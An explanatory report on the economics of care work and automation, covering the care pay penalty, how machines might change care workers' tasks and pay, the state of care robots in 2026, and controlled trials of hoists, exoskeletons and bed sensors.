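Care jobs also pay less than other jobs that need similar education, experience and skill, a gap researchers call the care penalty. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) followed 10,670 young Americans from 1982 to 1993 and compared what the same people earned in care jobs and in other jobs. It defined care as a face-to-face service that develops the recipient's capabilities, which includes the work of teachers and doctors as well as nursing assistants. *Who Cares* (Hirsch and Manzella, 2014) reports that the published version of the study found a penalty of 5% for women and 6% for men. Folbre (2020) found that American essential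 workers in care services earned about 19% less than other essential workers with similar characteristics.

England and colleagues offered several reasons for low pay in care work. People who need care often cannot pay for it, so wages depend on what their relatives can afford or how much tax voters are willing to pay. Care also becomes relatively expensive, as Baumol described, and if nobody will pay the higher price, workers come under pressure to accept less. Employers and the public may undervalue work that women do, and may see patience with a confused old man as a natural gift rather than a skill. Economists more often argue that people accept lower pay for work they find meaningful. Care workers may also be people who would earn less in any job.

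*Wages of Nurturant and Reproductive Care Workers* (Budig, Hodges and England, 2019) tested some of these explanations with data that followed one generation of Americans up to 2012. Before adjustment, women in face-to-face care jobs earned 4% more than women in non-care jobs, largely because the group includes well-educated professionals. But the same woman earned 9% less in care work than in other jobs, and 16% less after adjusting for education, experience and the skill the job required. The gap therefore did not arise because care workers would have earned less in any job.

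Comparing the same person's pay in care work and in other jobs doesn't rule out the meaningful-work explanation, because a woman who gives up 16% of her pay to do work she values would produce the same result. Hirsch and Manzella suggest a better test. When demand for care is low, employers can fill every post with people who like caring. As demand grows, they also have to recruit people who are indifferent to it or dislike it, so they have to raise pay for everyone. On this theory, the pay penalty for care work should shrink as societies age, and could become a bonus.

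Undervaluation of women's work, as far as researchers can measure it, explains a modest part of the penalty. When Budig and colleagues adjusted for the share of women in each job, the penalty fell from 16% to 14% for women and from 15% to 11% for men. This adjustment can't account for a belief that care in particular should be free because mothers provide it for free.

Researchers also disagree about the size of the penalty. Hirsch and Manzella scored every occupation on how much caring it involved and followed about 41,000 people who changed jobs. A job one standard deviation higher on their scale paid only 2% less. Budig and colleagues object that the scoring produces odd rankings, such as placing ambulance drivers above childcare workers on "assisting and caring for others".

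Automation would affect pay differently under each explanation. If pay is low because voters are reluctant to fund care, a machine won't change it unless it changes the fee. If people accept lower pay for pleasant or meaningful work, a hoist that prevents back pain makes the job more attractive, so employers can fill it at lower pay than they otherwise could. Workers could then be better off even as their pay fell behind pay in other jobs.

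### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists generally analyse automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats production as a set of tasks performed by either people or machines. Automation moves some tasks to machines, which reduces labour's share of income (displacement). It also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for labour in the tasks people still do. New tasks for people can raise labour demand further. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, call the net effect on wages ambiguous.

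Average pay equals income per worker times the share that goes to staff. Suppose a care company earns £40,000 a year per worker and spends 70% of it on pay, so average pay is £28,000. If machines let each worker look after 18% more people, the company earns £47,200 per worker. If the machines also reduce the staff's share to 60%, average pay is £28,320, a rise of 1%. If the share drops below about 59%, average pay falls. If a home's fee is fixed and it keeps the same residents and staff, it still earns £40,000 per worker and has to pay for the machines out of that.

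Demand for care could grow if each person cost less to look after. In England, fewer than half of requests for council funding succeed, so a council with a fixed budget could accept more people. A system that already serves everyone who qualifies would gain few new clients, so the hours saved would first make up for vacant posts and then reduce the number of jobs.

New tasks in care might include checking notes that software has drafted, or setting the point at which a bed sensor raises an alarm. *What makes new work different from more work?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) summarises research by Autor, Chin and colleagues, which found that new work earns a premium because it needs scarce expertise. Setting up sensors for forty residents with different illnesses might need that expertise, but walking to whichever room has an alarm probably wouldn't.

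### Which tasks machines take

Autor and Thompson argue that pay depends on which tasks in a job are automated, as well as how many. A job combines easy and hard tasks, and a worker has to be able to do all the ones that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task limits who can apply. When the easy tasks are automated, the job requires more skill on average, pay rises and fewer people qualify. Automating the hard tasks instead lets more people qualify and lowers pay.

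Their main example is two kinds of American clerk who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the checking and calculating that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

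Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its words were. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with 18% higher pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment over a decade, with the number of tasks held constant. They also calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, and this predicted later changes in pay.

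Scoring expertise by the rare words in job descriptions may work badly for care. "Help residents eat" contains no rare words, although feeding someone who may choke takes skill. In 1980, health and nursing aides scored 0.65 standard deviations below the average for all workers and dental assistants scored 2.11 above it, yet dental assistants earned only about 14% more than the aides. Autor and Thompson acknowledge a similar problem with executives, whose vague job descriptions produce low scores.

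Each of the main parts of a care worker's job has something easy and something hard that a machine might take.

| Task | Easy part: losing it should raise pay and narrow entry | Hard part: losing it should lower pay and widen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Fetching and positioning equipment | Having the strength to move a heavy adult |
| Night checks | Walking round to look into each room | Deciding which resident needs help |
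| Record-keeping | Copying the same figures into several forms | Writing clear notes in the national language |
| Dementia care | Answering repeated questions about the next meal | Responding to a frightened or grieving resident |

The need for physical strength keeps people out of care work much as a need for expertise would, though strength isn't expertise in Autor and Thompson's sense. A good hoist would let people with weaker backs apply and older workers stay longer, which would ease the shortage and reduce the pressure to raise pay. Software that turns speech into notes could open the job to migrants who speak the language well enough to comfort a resident but struggle to write it.

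If machines took over most of the lifting, rounds and paperwork, care workers would spend more of each shift on dementia care. The average hour would require more skill and, by Autor and Thompson's argument, should pay more, but only if employers insist on that skill. Most care workers in England lack even a level 2 qualification, so the job is open to almost anyone willing to do it. Budig and colleagues found a pay bonus of 8% for women and 19% for men in care occupations that require both a degree and a licence, and a pay penalty of 6% to 8% in those that require neither. Without a recognised qualification in dementia care, the job could become harder but pay no more.

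Autor and Thompson also assume that when a job becomes more productive, demand for its output grows more than proportionally. Demand from a council with a fixed budget grows only proportionally, because halving the cost per person lets it serve twice as many people. Where need determines the number of clients, demand hardly responds, and losing the hard tasks could lower care workers' pay without creating the extra jobs that inventory clerks got.

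### Workers from other sectors

Pay in care also depends on what other jobs are available. If AI reduces hiring in offices, some people who would have become clerks or junior analysts may apply to care homes. In Autor and Thompson's model, workers whose expertise has lost its value compete for jobs that require no expertise. Autor and Thompson cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that people who lost routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. More applicants would ease the shortage of care workers and remove much of the pressure on employers to raise pay.

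Many workers have already come from abroad to work in England's care sector. They filled many vacancies, but the typical care worker still earns little more than the minimum wage. Visa rules tied many of these migrants to a sponsoring employer. Former office staff who moved into care would be freer to leave, so they might have more bargaining power.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 don't yet show large numbers of office workers moving into care. In England, the number of care posts held by British nationals is still falling. In the United States, 92% of the care providers that the trade body AHCA surveyed in May 2025 had raised pay in the previous year to recruit or keep staff, according to its *2026 Long Term Care Workforce Report* (2026). AHCA has an interest in showing that its members pay more and need help, but employers would have had less reason to raise pay if many former office workers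 had been applying for jobs.

### Whether richer societies will pay more for attention

Higher productivity could also raise care workers' pay. If AI makes most goods and services cheap, people will have more to spend on what machines can't supply, and patient human care may be among the things they want most. Hirsch and Manzella's reasoning about demand supports this, since employers who need many more care workers must eventually raise pay to attract people who don't especially want to do the work. They also point out that the quality of care is hard to monitor, which gives employers a reason to pay well for staff they can trust.

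The median wage of US direct care workers rose by 21% after inflation between 2014 and 2024, according to PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025). It rose by 28% in home care and by 23% in nursing homes.

The number of certified nursing assistants fell by 20% over the same decade, from 616,550 to about 492,000, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. If higher demand for human attention had caused the rise in nursing-home pay, the number of workers should have risen too. Higher pay for fewer workers looks more like a shortage of applicants. In that case, the pay gains could shrink if office workers moved into care.

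Most of the money also comes from people who don't receive the care. A rich family can pay more for a companion who stays all afternoon, but residents on Medicaid depend on what voters and officials decide to spend. So far, nursing homes don't seem to be paying a premium for hands-on care. In the 2025–26 salary survey that AHCA cites, nursing assistants' pay rose 3.41%, the same as registered nurses' pay and slightly less than the 3.63% for directors of nursing.

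## Demonstrations and pilots: what machines can do in care in 2026

Machines can help with a much larger share of care workers' paid hours on some tasks than on others. In 2026, robots and software talk to residents, remind them to drink, monitor them at night and carry small items. Machines that could lift, wash or change a resident without a worker's help are mostly still in laboratories.

| Task | Most capable machine | Stage | Who controls it | What a person still does |
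|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and transfer | AIREC, a humanoid on wheels | Laboratory, with a mannequin | Software replaying a recorded movement | Moves every real resident, often with a hoist |
| Turning in bed | Research robots | Laboratory | Planning software, or copies of an operator's movements | Nearly all of it |
| Washing | Robot arm with a soft hand | Laboratory, with a mannequin | Software following clinicians' movements | All of it |
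| Toileting | Humanoids from a Shenzhen company | Maker's description | Unclear | Nearly all of it |
| Feeding | Stretch 4, an arm on a wheeled base | Pilots | The person eating, by phone | Prepares food, watches for choking |
| Fetching and tidying | Wheeled humanoids | In use in one Shenzhen home | Software; remote operators for some models | Handles anything unusual |
| Night watching | Bed and room sensors | Ordinary use | Software | Goes to the resident |
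| Conversation | Social robots | Ordinary use in some homes | Software | Responds to grief, fear or illness |
| Reminders | Stretch 4 | Pilot in one couple's home | Software following a written routine | Writes the routine, deals with refusals |
| Records | Software that drafts notes from speech | Ordinary use | The worker | Checks the note |

### Lifting and turning

Japanese care workers lift people about 40 times a day on average, according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The usual machine for this is a hoist. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first time a humanoid robot has completed a bed-to-wheelchair transfer without human help. Their robot, AIREC, lifted a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, turned 90 degrees and put it in a wheelchair.

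The team trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements in a simulation and earns points for useful ones. The program earned points for keeping the robot's arms close to the person's shoulders and thighs, and for moving the person only while holding them close. The researchers also sketched a path from bed to chair. Without this guidance, only one of five training runs on the harder version of the task succeeded. In the other four, the simulated robot carried the person upside down by the ankles once, threw them overhead twice and flipped them through a full circle once. With the guidance, all five runs produced much the same carry.

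The physical robot then replayed a recorded movement without adjusting to what the mannequin did, and the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and according to APPSO, the team had loosely secured its wrists and knees. Holding a 50 kg adult would take about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, and Miller and colleagues consider safety the more fundamental problem, because a typical neural network can't be guaranteed to avoid dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly.

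Japanese robots had already moved real people from bed to chair between 2006 and 2015. They followed a set path while a caregiver lifted the person's legs and adjusted for their height. Unlike them, AIREC needs no caregiver during the transfer, but it has not yet lifted a person. The Chinese technology outlet 脑极体 (2026) notes in *护工不是人* that RIBA, one of the older machines, and the later Robear never got beyond prototypes. The care robots that survived in Japan were mostly small and did one job, such as sensing whether someone was in bed.

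Turning someone in bed is at a similar stage. Miller and colleagues cite one system that plans how to roll a person from their back onto their side, and others that copy movements a remote operator made first, such as sitting someone up. A robot that repeats a fixed movement can't respond well if the person pushes back.

### Washing, toileting and feeding

In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) studied how people wash each other by recording three clinicians washing six volunteers with wet wipes. Each of the clinicians' gloves had 65 pressure sensors. The team transferred the movements to a robot arm with a soft hand, which wiped a mannequin. When the robot only replayed the movements, it often lost contact or pressed too hard, so the researchers added a pressure-sensing glove and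 software that moved the hand in or out to match the clinician's pressure. They state that current bathing robots are not safe or reliable enough for the task.

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much success rates depend on the definition of success. In a simulation, robots had to touch, push or scrub a person's forearm, upper arm or abdomen, and each control system made 140 attempts. The best system, in which a language model chose among scripted movements, completed the task in 72.9% of attempts, but it both completed the task and stayed within the force limits in only 56.4%. A second system, VoxPoser, pressed lightly but completed just 27.9%, often because it moved too weakly to scrub. A general-purpose robot model called π0.5 succeeded once, and on the wrong part of the body. The team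 had not trained π0.5 for this task, so its result shows the risk of using such models without further training but doesn't measure what they could learn.

The project behind AIREC aims to have a robot change nappies by 2030, according to APPSO. The task combines lifting, turning and washing. APPSO also reports that a Shenzhen company offers two series of humanoids, Tianshu and Tianji, designed to help disabled older people with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing. APPSO describes these products but gives no success rates or number of machines in use, so its report is not evidence that they work.

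Simpler equipment is easier to find. Since July 2026, Taiwan's public care scheme has rented out 17 approved devices, including bathing and toileting aids, care beds and safety monitors, according to Lin (2026) in *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*. An assessor must first confirm that a device suits the person.

Robots can already help some people feed themselves. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4* (2026) describes people with quadriplegia using a robot arm on a wheeled base, which they control from a phone, to eat, fetch a drink and close blinds. The robot gives independence to someone who thinks clearly but can barely move. It offers much less to a man with dementia who forgets to swallow, because he can't direct it and still needs someone to watch him.

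*GenPHRI* (2026) describes wider research on feeding, bathing and dressing, including dressing software that researchers trained in simulation and transferred to real robots. Each new request still takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to choose the person's posture, arrange the simulated room and define how the robot may touch them.

### Why bodies are harder than car parts

A care robot has to touch a body that gives way, bends at the joints and moves by itself, whereas a factory robot can handle thousands of identical parts, each in the same position. A study by He and colleagues set force limits at 35% of published pain thresholds, which gave 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen, the latter roughly the weight of two litres of water. With stricter limits of 20%, which frail skin may well need, the best system's success rate fell to 35.0%.

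Care robots also have to work with different bodies. In simulation, AIREC's software worked for people 115 to 180 cm tall and weighing 11 to 33 kg, although the tallest barely fitted the compact wheelchair. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded healthy volunteers aged 22 to 31 sitting upright on a stool, but washing an 85-year-old who is in bed and can no longer straighten their knees requires different movements.

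When Miller and colleagues added random pushes to imitate spasms, the simulated robot used a tighter hold, which could break a rib in a woman with osteoporosis. The team considers whole-body touch sensors essential for future versions.

Designing a robot to respect consent is harder than limiting the force it uses. A resident may agree to a wash and change her mind during it, and a good worker who notices her shoulders stiffen will stop. None of the bathing benchmark's scores measures whether a robot can do this. Research ethics rules kept Lakshmipathy and colleagues from recording how clinicians wash the chest and pelvis, so their data lack much of what a robot would need for incontinence care.

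Companies can't let a robot fail ten thousand times on real people, as 脑极体 points out, and simulation only partly solves the problem. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated rooms at once and got competitive results in about an hour on one graphics card. But the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so the software could push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The researchers had to find and correct this error before the demonstration. A nursing home can't discover such errors by trial, because a resident who is dropped may break a hip and die as a result.

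脑极体 expects care robots to reach institutions before private homes, because institutions have staff present and more standard beds and routines. Responsibility for an accident is also easier to establish there. In a private home, the manufacturer, the software company and the family might blame one another.

### Fetching, housework and remote control

Fetching and tidying don't require touching a frail person. Hospital nurses spend about 15% of their working hours on such logistics, according to a Fraunhofer institute figure that Müller reports in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*. If robots did all of it, each nurse could care for at most 18% more patients. Staff often have to load and unload older transport robots, which reduces the time saved. The institute, the Charité hospital and a Berlin company are still adapting an existing robot, Workerbot9,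 to check supplies by camera, fetch what is missing and open doors and drawers.

Companies are selling or testing similar abilities in private homes:

- A Wuhan company announced in June that it would lend 100 humanoids to households free of charge from the third quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).
- A San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean cluttered homes as a service, as Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*.
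- Weave Robotics has opened orders for Isaac 1, which sorts laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026).

None of these offers includes bodily care.

The best-known home humanoid, 1X's NEO, depends heavily on people. Its hands can sense that a grape is slipping and cradle it instead of squeezing harder, a skill that washing someone would also need. But engineers pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the demonstration, as 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*. The company plans for AI to do some tasks and remote operators the rest. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO can carry 25 kg for sustained periods, so it couldn't carry most adults even with a skilled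 operator.

A remotely controlled robot moves work elsewhere without necessarily reducing it. If an operator spends an hour making NEO tidy a bedroom, the task has still taken an hour of human work. The arrangement saves labour only if one operator can supervise several robots. It could also save money by using operators in countries with lower wages, which would make care less tied to where the person is. It also lets a stranger see inside an older person's home, and Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, notes privacy concerns.

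Videos of robots can hide the operator and how long a task takes, and few companies disclose both. One exception is Hello Robot, whose page for its previous model, *Introducing Stretch 3*, labels the footage as remotely controlled and shown at up to four times normal speed.

### Companionship, reminders and night watching

Some of the most visible robots in nursing homes entertain people. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes six robots at Shenzhen Nursing Home. One recites poetry, one leads tai chi, one plays Chinese chess and one listens to a woman's stories and summarises her feelings. Another walks over to a resident who calls it. The sixth, a wheeled humanoid called X Square 0755, delivers items, folds clothes and tidies tables. The article mentions no lifting, washing or toileting. The home's vice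 president says robots play a growing part in companionship and "psychological counseling", but the article gives no figures for staff time.

Social robots have also become part of the routine in some German care facilities, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). They chat with older people and remind them to take their medicines. A robot that leads tai chi might free a worker for half an hour, unless the worker has to stay in the room in case someone falls.

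Fluent speech is no longer the main obstacle to using machines for conversation in care. A current language model could probably give a kind answer to a woman who keeps asking for her dead husband, but someone who knows her still has to decide whether to tell her that he has died.

A pilot in Durham, New Hampshire, comes closer to the work of a home care aide. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes one Stretch 4 in the apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59. Brian has a brain injury and dementia, and Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. They had struggled to find enough home care workers. Several times a day, the robot leaves its charging station and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, or prompts him to eat or drink. If he agrees to exercise, it plays a workout video on its screen.

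A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot with public research money. Lin explains that Robbie follows a care routine that people wrote and posted on the wall. The robot doesn't decide what Brian should eat or whether to change his medicines. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him for long, but now she can go shopping. This helps the family, but it mainly saves unpaid time, and one household isn't enough to predict what would happen elsewhere.

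Stretch 4 is also deliberately simple, with wheels and one arm. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, according to ABC News, and one that trips could injure a person who can't get out of its way.

Night monitoring and record-keeping rely more on software than on robots, and a worker still has to answer the alarms and check the draft notes. Trials have measured how much time sensors and drafting software save, and how lifting aids affect workers' backs.

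### What AI exposure scores measure

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a job with an exposure score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) uses two. One rates whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could reduce the time each task takes. The other, from 2021, links uses of AI to the abilities an occupation requires. Yu compared these scores with 21 ratings of hazards, dirt, repetition and lack of discretion in 754 American occupations. Nursing assistants were in a group of 286 occupations, covering about 41 million jobs, that had worse conditions and lower AI exposure than the median.

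A low score doesn't prove that care jobs are safe from automation. Neither measure tracks whether employers use the technology or cut jobs. The language-model score also largely leaves out robots, so a nursing assistant's score would stay the same even if AIREC began lifting real residents. Software can also change a job without doing any of its tasks, for instance by setting a home care worker's route and timing each visit.

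The scores also don't show which hardship a given system would reduce, or whether workers want that part of the job changed, so Yu's group shouldn't be read as a list of hard jobs that AI will soon make easier. Much of the link between exposure and conditions reflects how physical the work is. Under the language-model measure, jobs with one standard deviation more exposure had conditions 0.34 standard deviations better. Adjusting for physical demands reduced that difference to 0.09. The ratings leave out pay, emotional demands and unstable hours, which matter a great deal in care.

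### From one lift to forty a day

A successful demonstration proves that a machine can do a task at least once under test conditions. AIREC has passed such a test with a light mannequin in a replica bedroom. A nursing home would need to know how often the robot fails. In the earlier example of a home with 60 residents and 20 full-time workers, about 14 people work on an average day and do roughly 570 lifts, at 40 each. If a robot did all of them and failed once in 1,000 lifts, the home would have a failed lift about every two days. At one failure in 10,000, it would have one every two and a half weeks.

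To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 lifts, testers would need about 30,000 lifts in a row without a failure. The example home would perform that many in under two months, so the test is feasible if someone stands ready to catch the resident each time.

Price is easier to judge than reliability. Hello Robot's *Buy Stretch 4* lists the robot at $29,950, but individuals can't simply order one for home care. Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* describes a pilot in which engineers and an occupational therapist bring the robot to a few homes. The table spreads each purchase price over five years and converts it into hours of pay at the American care worker's median wage of $17.36 an hour.

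| Robot | Price | Main tasks | Paid care it must save each day to cover its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 4 | $29,950 | Reminders, fetching | 57 minutes |
| NEO | $20,000 | Housework | 38 minutes |
| Isaac 1 | $7,999 | Laundry, beds, tidying | 15 minutes |

These thresholds seem within reach, but they leave out repairs, supervision and remote operators' wages. With a subscription, they rise to 57 minutes for NEO ($499 a month) and 51 minutes for Isaac 1 ($449 a month). The time saved must also be time that somebody now pays for. Robbie could free Brenda for an hour a day without reducing spending on paid care.

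The effect on staff is hardest to see in a demonstration, because the preparation happens off camera. Before AIREC could lift the mannequin, researchers had to match the simulated bed, wheelchair and body precisely to the real ones. If a care worker had to do this before each transfer, using a hoist would probably be quicker.

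## Controlled trials of lifting aids, sensors, companion robots and AI record-keeping

Controlled trials compare workers who get a device with similar workers who don't. The comparison is needed because managers often buy hoists after a bad year for back injuries, and injuries may then return to their usual level even if nobody uses the hoists. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the device. Colleagues share equipment, so researchers usually assign whole wards or homes at random, a design called a cluster-randomised trial.

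### Hoists and ceiling lifts

Hegewald, Berge and colleagues (2018) screened 9,554 publications for *Do Technical Aids for Patient Handling Prevent Musculoskeletal Complaints* and found eleven controlled studies of powered lifting equipment, only one of them randomised. The four studies that were similar enough to combine suggest that the equipment reduces injury claims by 22%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fits the data) from 10% to 32%. In the long-term care units of one study, claims fell by 29%, but the interval ran from a 51% fall to a 3% rise.

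Part of the 22% may come from the bad-year effect, because in one of the four studies hospitals gave the lifts to high-risk units, where injury rates had the most room to fall back to normal. Claims also exclude injuries that workers don't report. Hegewald and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

The one randomised trial, which Yassi and colleagues published in 2001, divided nine hospital wards into three groups. Injury claims per 100,000 paid hours rose from 5.1 to 7.6 on wards that carried on as usual. They fell from 6.3 to 5.3 on wards that taught safe lifting, and from 9.3 to 6.1 on wards that aimed to end strenuous lifting. This last group started with nearly twice the injury rate of the wards that carried on as usual. It also used sliding sheets and other small aids, so the effect of the hoists can't be isolated.

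Evidence that hoists reduce back pain is weaker. In the only study of home care nurses, the average number of lifts nurses logged fell from 35 to 21 after they received hoists, and stayed at 24 in the comparison group. The share of nurses with back pain in the past year fell from 74% to 64%, while in the comparison group it rose from 62% to 66%. The researchers suspected that relatives had begun using the hoists when no nurse was there, which would mean that some of the lifting had moved from paid to unpaid carers.

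Richarz, Tamayo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of mechanical devices for lifting and transferring of patients*, also rate the evidence as low certainty for injuries and very low certainty for back pain. They estimated how much the effect on injuries might vary between workplaces, and read the result as favourable. But their range runs from −1.07 to 3.28, where zero means no effect, so a new workplace could plausibly see no benefit. They cite research suggesting that back pain may take two to six years to improve, longer than most studies last.

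The reported gains from some safe-handling programmes are much larger. *Barriers and Facilitators for the Use of Patient Lifts by Healthcare Workers* (Khairallah, Mowafi and colleagues, 2024) cites American projects that combined lifts, training and a safe-lifting policy, in which transfer injuries fell by 62% and lost workdays by 86%. In a study of 11,603 American nursing home staff, listed in *Interventions to reduce work-related musculoskeletal disorders among healthcare staff in nursing homes*, compensation claims fell by 11% in the first year and 14% in the second. The smaller figures are a safer guide to what a large employer could expect.

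Staff at a single nursing home would struggle to notice a 22% reduction in injuries. Hegewald and colleagues report that American nursing assistants had 18.7 recorded sprains, strains and disc tears per 1,000 workers in 2015. At that rate, a home with 20 nursing assistants would have about one case every three years, and lifts that prevented 22% of cases would prevent one every 12 years. Across a million workers, the lifts would prevent about 4,000 cases a year.

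Ceiling lifts can pay for themselves, but this can depend on which savings are counted. Richarz and colleagues examined two studies and assumed that the lifts would last 12 years. One employer recovered its money in the tenth year and the other within three to four years. These results include indirect savings, such as lower recruitment costs, which the team assumed to be twice the direct savings on injury claims. On direct savings alone, only the second employer would recover its money within 12 years.

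### Why lifts stand unused

Khairallah and colleagues cite evidence that staff used mechanical lifts in only 21% of transfers, although lifts were widely available. They also report that 82% of patient-handling injuries happened without a lift, and that injury rates were 4.7 times as high without one. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the two percentages. If 79% of transfers and 82% of injuries involved no lift, the injury rate per transfer would be only about 1.2 times as high without one. The figures may come from different workplaces, and staff may save the lifts for the heaviest patients.

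The review covers 57 studies, most of them American and about half set in acute hospitals. Thirteen studies reported lack of time as a barrier, nine reported staff shortages and eight reported peer pressure to keep to existing practice. Six mentioned missing equipment and six inconvenient storage. These counts don't measure how much each barrier reduces use. Several barriers can also arise at once, for example when a resident urgently needs the toilet, the hoist is charging at the other end of the corridor and the colleague who could help says that everyone there lifts by hand.

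Homes that are short of staff have the least time to use lifting equipment that might prevent injuries to workers. Support from managers was the factor most often reported to help workers use the equipment, in 11 studies, followed by a rule limiting manual lifting, in nine. Such a rule makes the extra time the equipment takes part of the job, so workers no longer have to justify it to colleagues.

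### From two workers to one

Lifting equipment saves paid time most clearly when it lets one worker do a transfer that used to need two. Panasonic's Resyone is an electric bed, half of which detaches and becomes a wheelchair. The worker moves the resident onto that half, then presses buttons to separate it from the bed and raise the resident to a sitting position.

*Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* (2022) followed 17 care workers in a Japanese nursing home that installed one Resyone. Pairs of workers carried out about 60% of transfers in the week before it arrived, 22% three weeks after, and none 11 months after. All the transfers involved the same resident, a man in his early eighties who weighed 50 to 60 kg. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't rule out that staff changed how they moved him for reasons unrelated to the machine.

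The workers seem to have needed time to learn to use the machine. After three weeks, 38% agreed at least somewhat that it let them help effectively, and after 11 months 62% did. Smaller workers could now move the resident alone and get him up when he was ready instead of waiting for a colleague. But the wheelchair weighed about 50 kg, couldn't cross a 5 mm step, and let him slide forward more easily than an ordinary one. Workers still had to shift him across the bed by hand.

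The study didn't report minutes saved. If the man had eight transfers a day and each took five minutes, ending the two-person transfers would free about 24 minutes of a second worker's time. Each Resyone replaces one resident's bed, so a home would have to buy one for every resident whose transfers it wanted to change. A Japanese survey cited in the study found that facilities with transfer robots were as likely to use them rarely as to use them often.

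English councils are trying to make the same change in home care with better hoists and handling techniques. Whitehead, Rooney and colleagues (2022), in *‘Single-handed care’ initiatives and reviews of double-handed homecare packages*, surveyed councils about their reviews of whether clients with two care workers per visit could manage with one. Of the 76 councils that replied, 53 reported a total of 12,129 reviews in 2019. In nearly half the councils, at least 60% of reviews left two workers in place for every visit. Earlier reports from smaller groups of councils found reductions in 17% to 44% of cases.

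Each review took about nine hours, usually of an occupational therapist's time. If a client has four half-hour visits a day, removing the second worker saves two hours a day, so the nine hours are recovered in less than a week when a review succeeds. If only one review in four succeeds, each success requires 36 hours of reviewing, which take 18 days to recover. The saving is still large compared with what most care devices offer.

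Councils reported resistance from home care companies, which some blamed on excessive caution and myths about handling rules. Losing the second worker would also halve the companies' income from the visit where councils pay by the hour. The remaining worker would have no witness and no one to help if something went wrong. Whitehead and colleagues found no studies of how clients felt about having one worker instead of two. Councils say the change improves dignity and privacy, which is plausible, but they need to ask the clients and track injuries among the workers.

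### Worn supports

An exoskeleton is a frame that a worker wears to take some of the strain off the back. Passive models use springs or elastic, and active ones have motors. *Ambivalent acceptance of active exoskeletons in long-term care* (Hofstetter, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports on staff with back pain in three German care homes who were given a motorised model, the HAL Lumbar Type, for 90 days. Questionnaires from 15 staff showed no overall fall in pain. Some reported less disability, while others reported a worse quality of life.

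The study had no comparison group and didn't record how long anyone wore the device, so it can't establish whether the device works. The interviews with nine staff are more informative. They felt supported when leaning forward or moving residents, but found the 3.1 kg device hot, awkward in small rooms and slow to put on, so they wore it only for selected heavy tasks. A care worker who lifts someone, answers a bell and then kneels to put on a resident's sock may not find it worth strapping in for each lift.

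*Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care* (Sieber, Voß and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of spring-type supports. The trial's results should be a better guide to whether cheaper, simpler devices prevent pain.

### Night sensors and false alarms

The simplest monitoring robot is a mat on the bed. It picks up movement, heartbeat and breathing, and software estimates from these signals whether the resident is asleep, sitting up or leaving the bed. A worker can check a screen before opening the door, and change the resident's pad when the resident is already awake.

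*Comparison of the Mental Burden on Nursing Care Providers* (Itoh, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tested these mats in a Tokyo nursing home for eight weeks. All 40 residents on one floor had them, and 40 residents on the floor above did not. The researchers didn't assign the floors at random. Twelve care workers on the floor with mats and ten on the other filled in a questionnaire about tension, anger, fatigue and other moods.

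Mood disturbance fell by 3.67 points among workers with sensors and rose by 4.70 among the others. The difference of 8.37 points is just above the 8 points the researchers considered meaningful. But its confidence interval runs from an improvement of 32 points to a worsening of 15, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or real harm. Narrowing the uncertainty to 8 points either way would take about 190 workers, assuming the same spread of answers. The result is therefore only weak evidence that sensors have no effect on stress.

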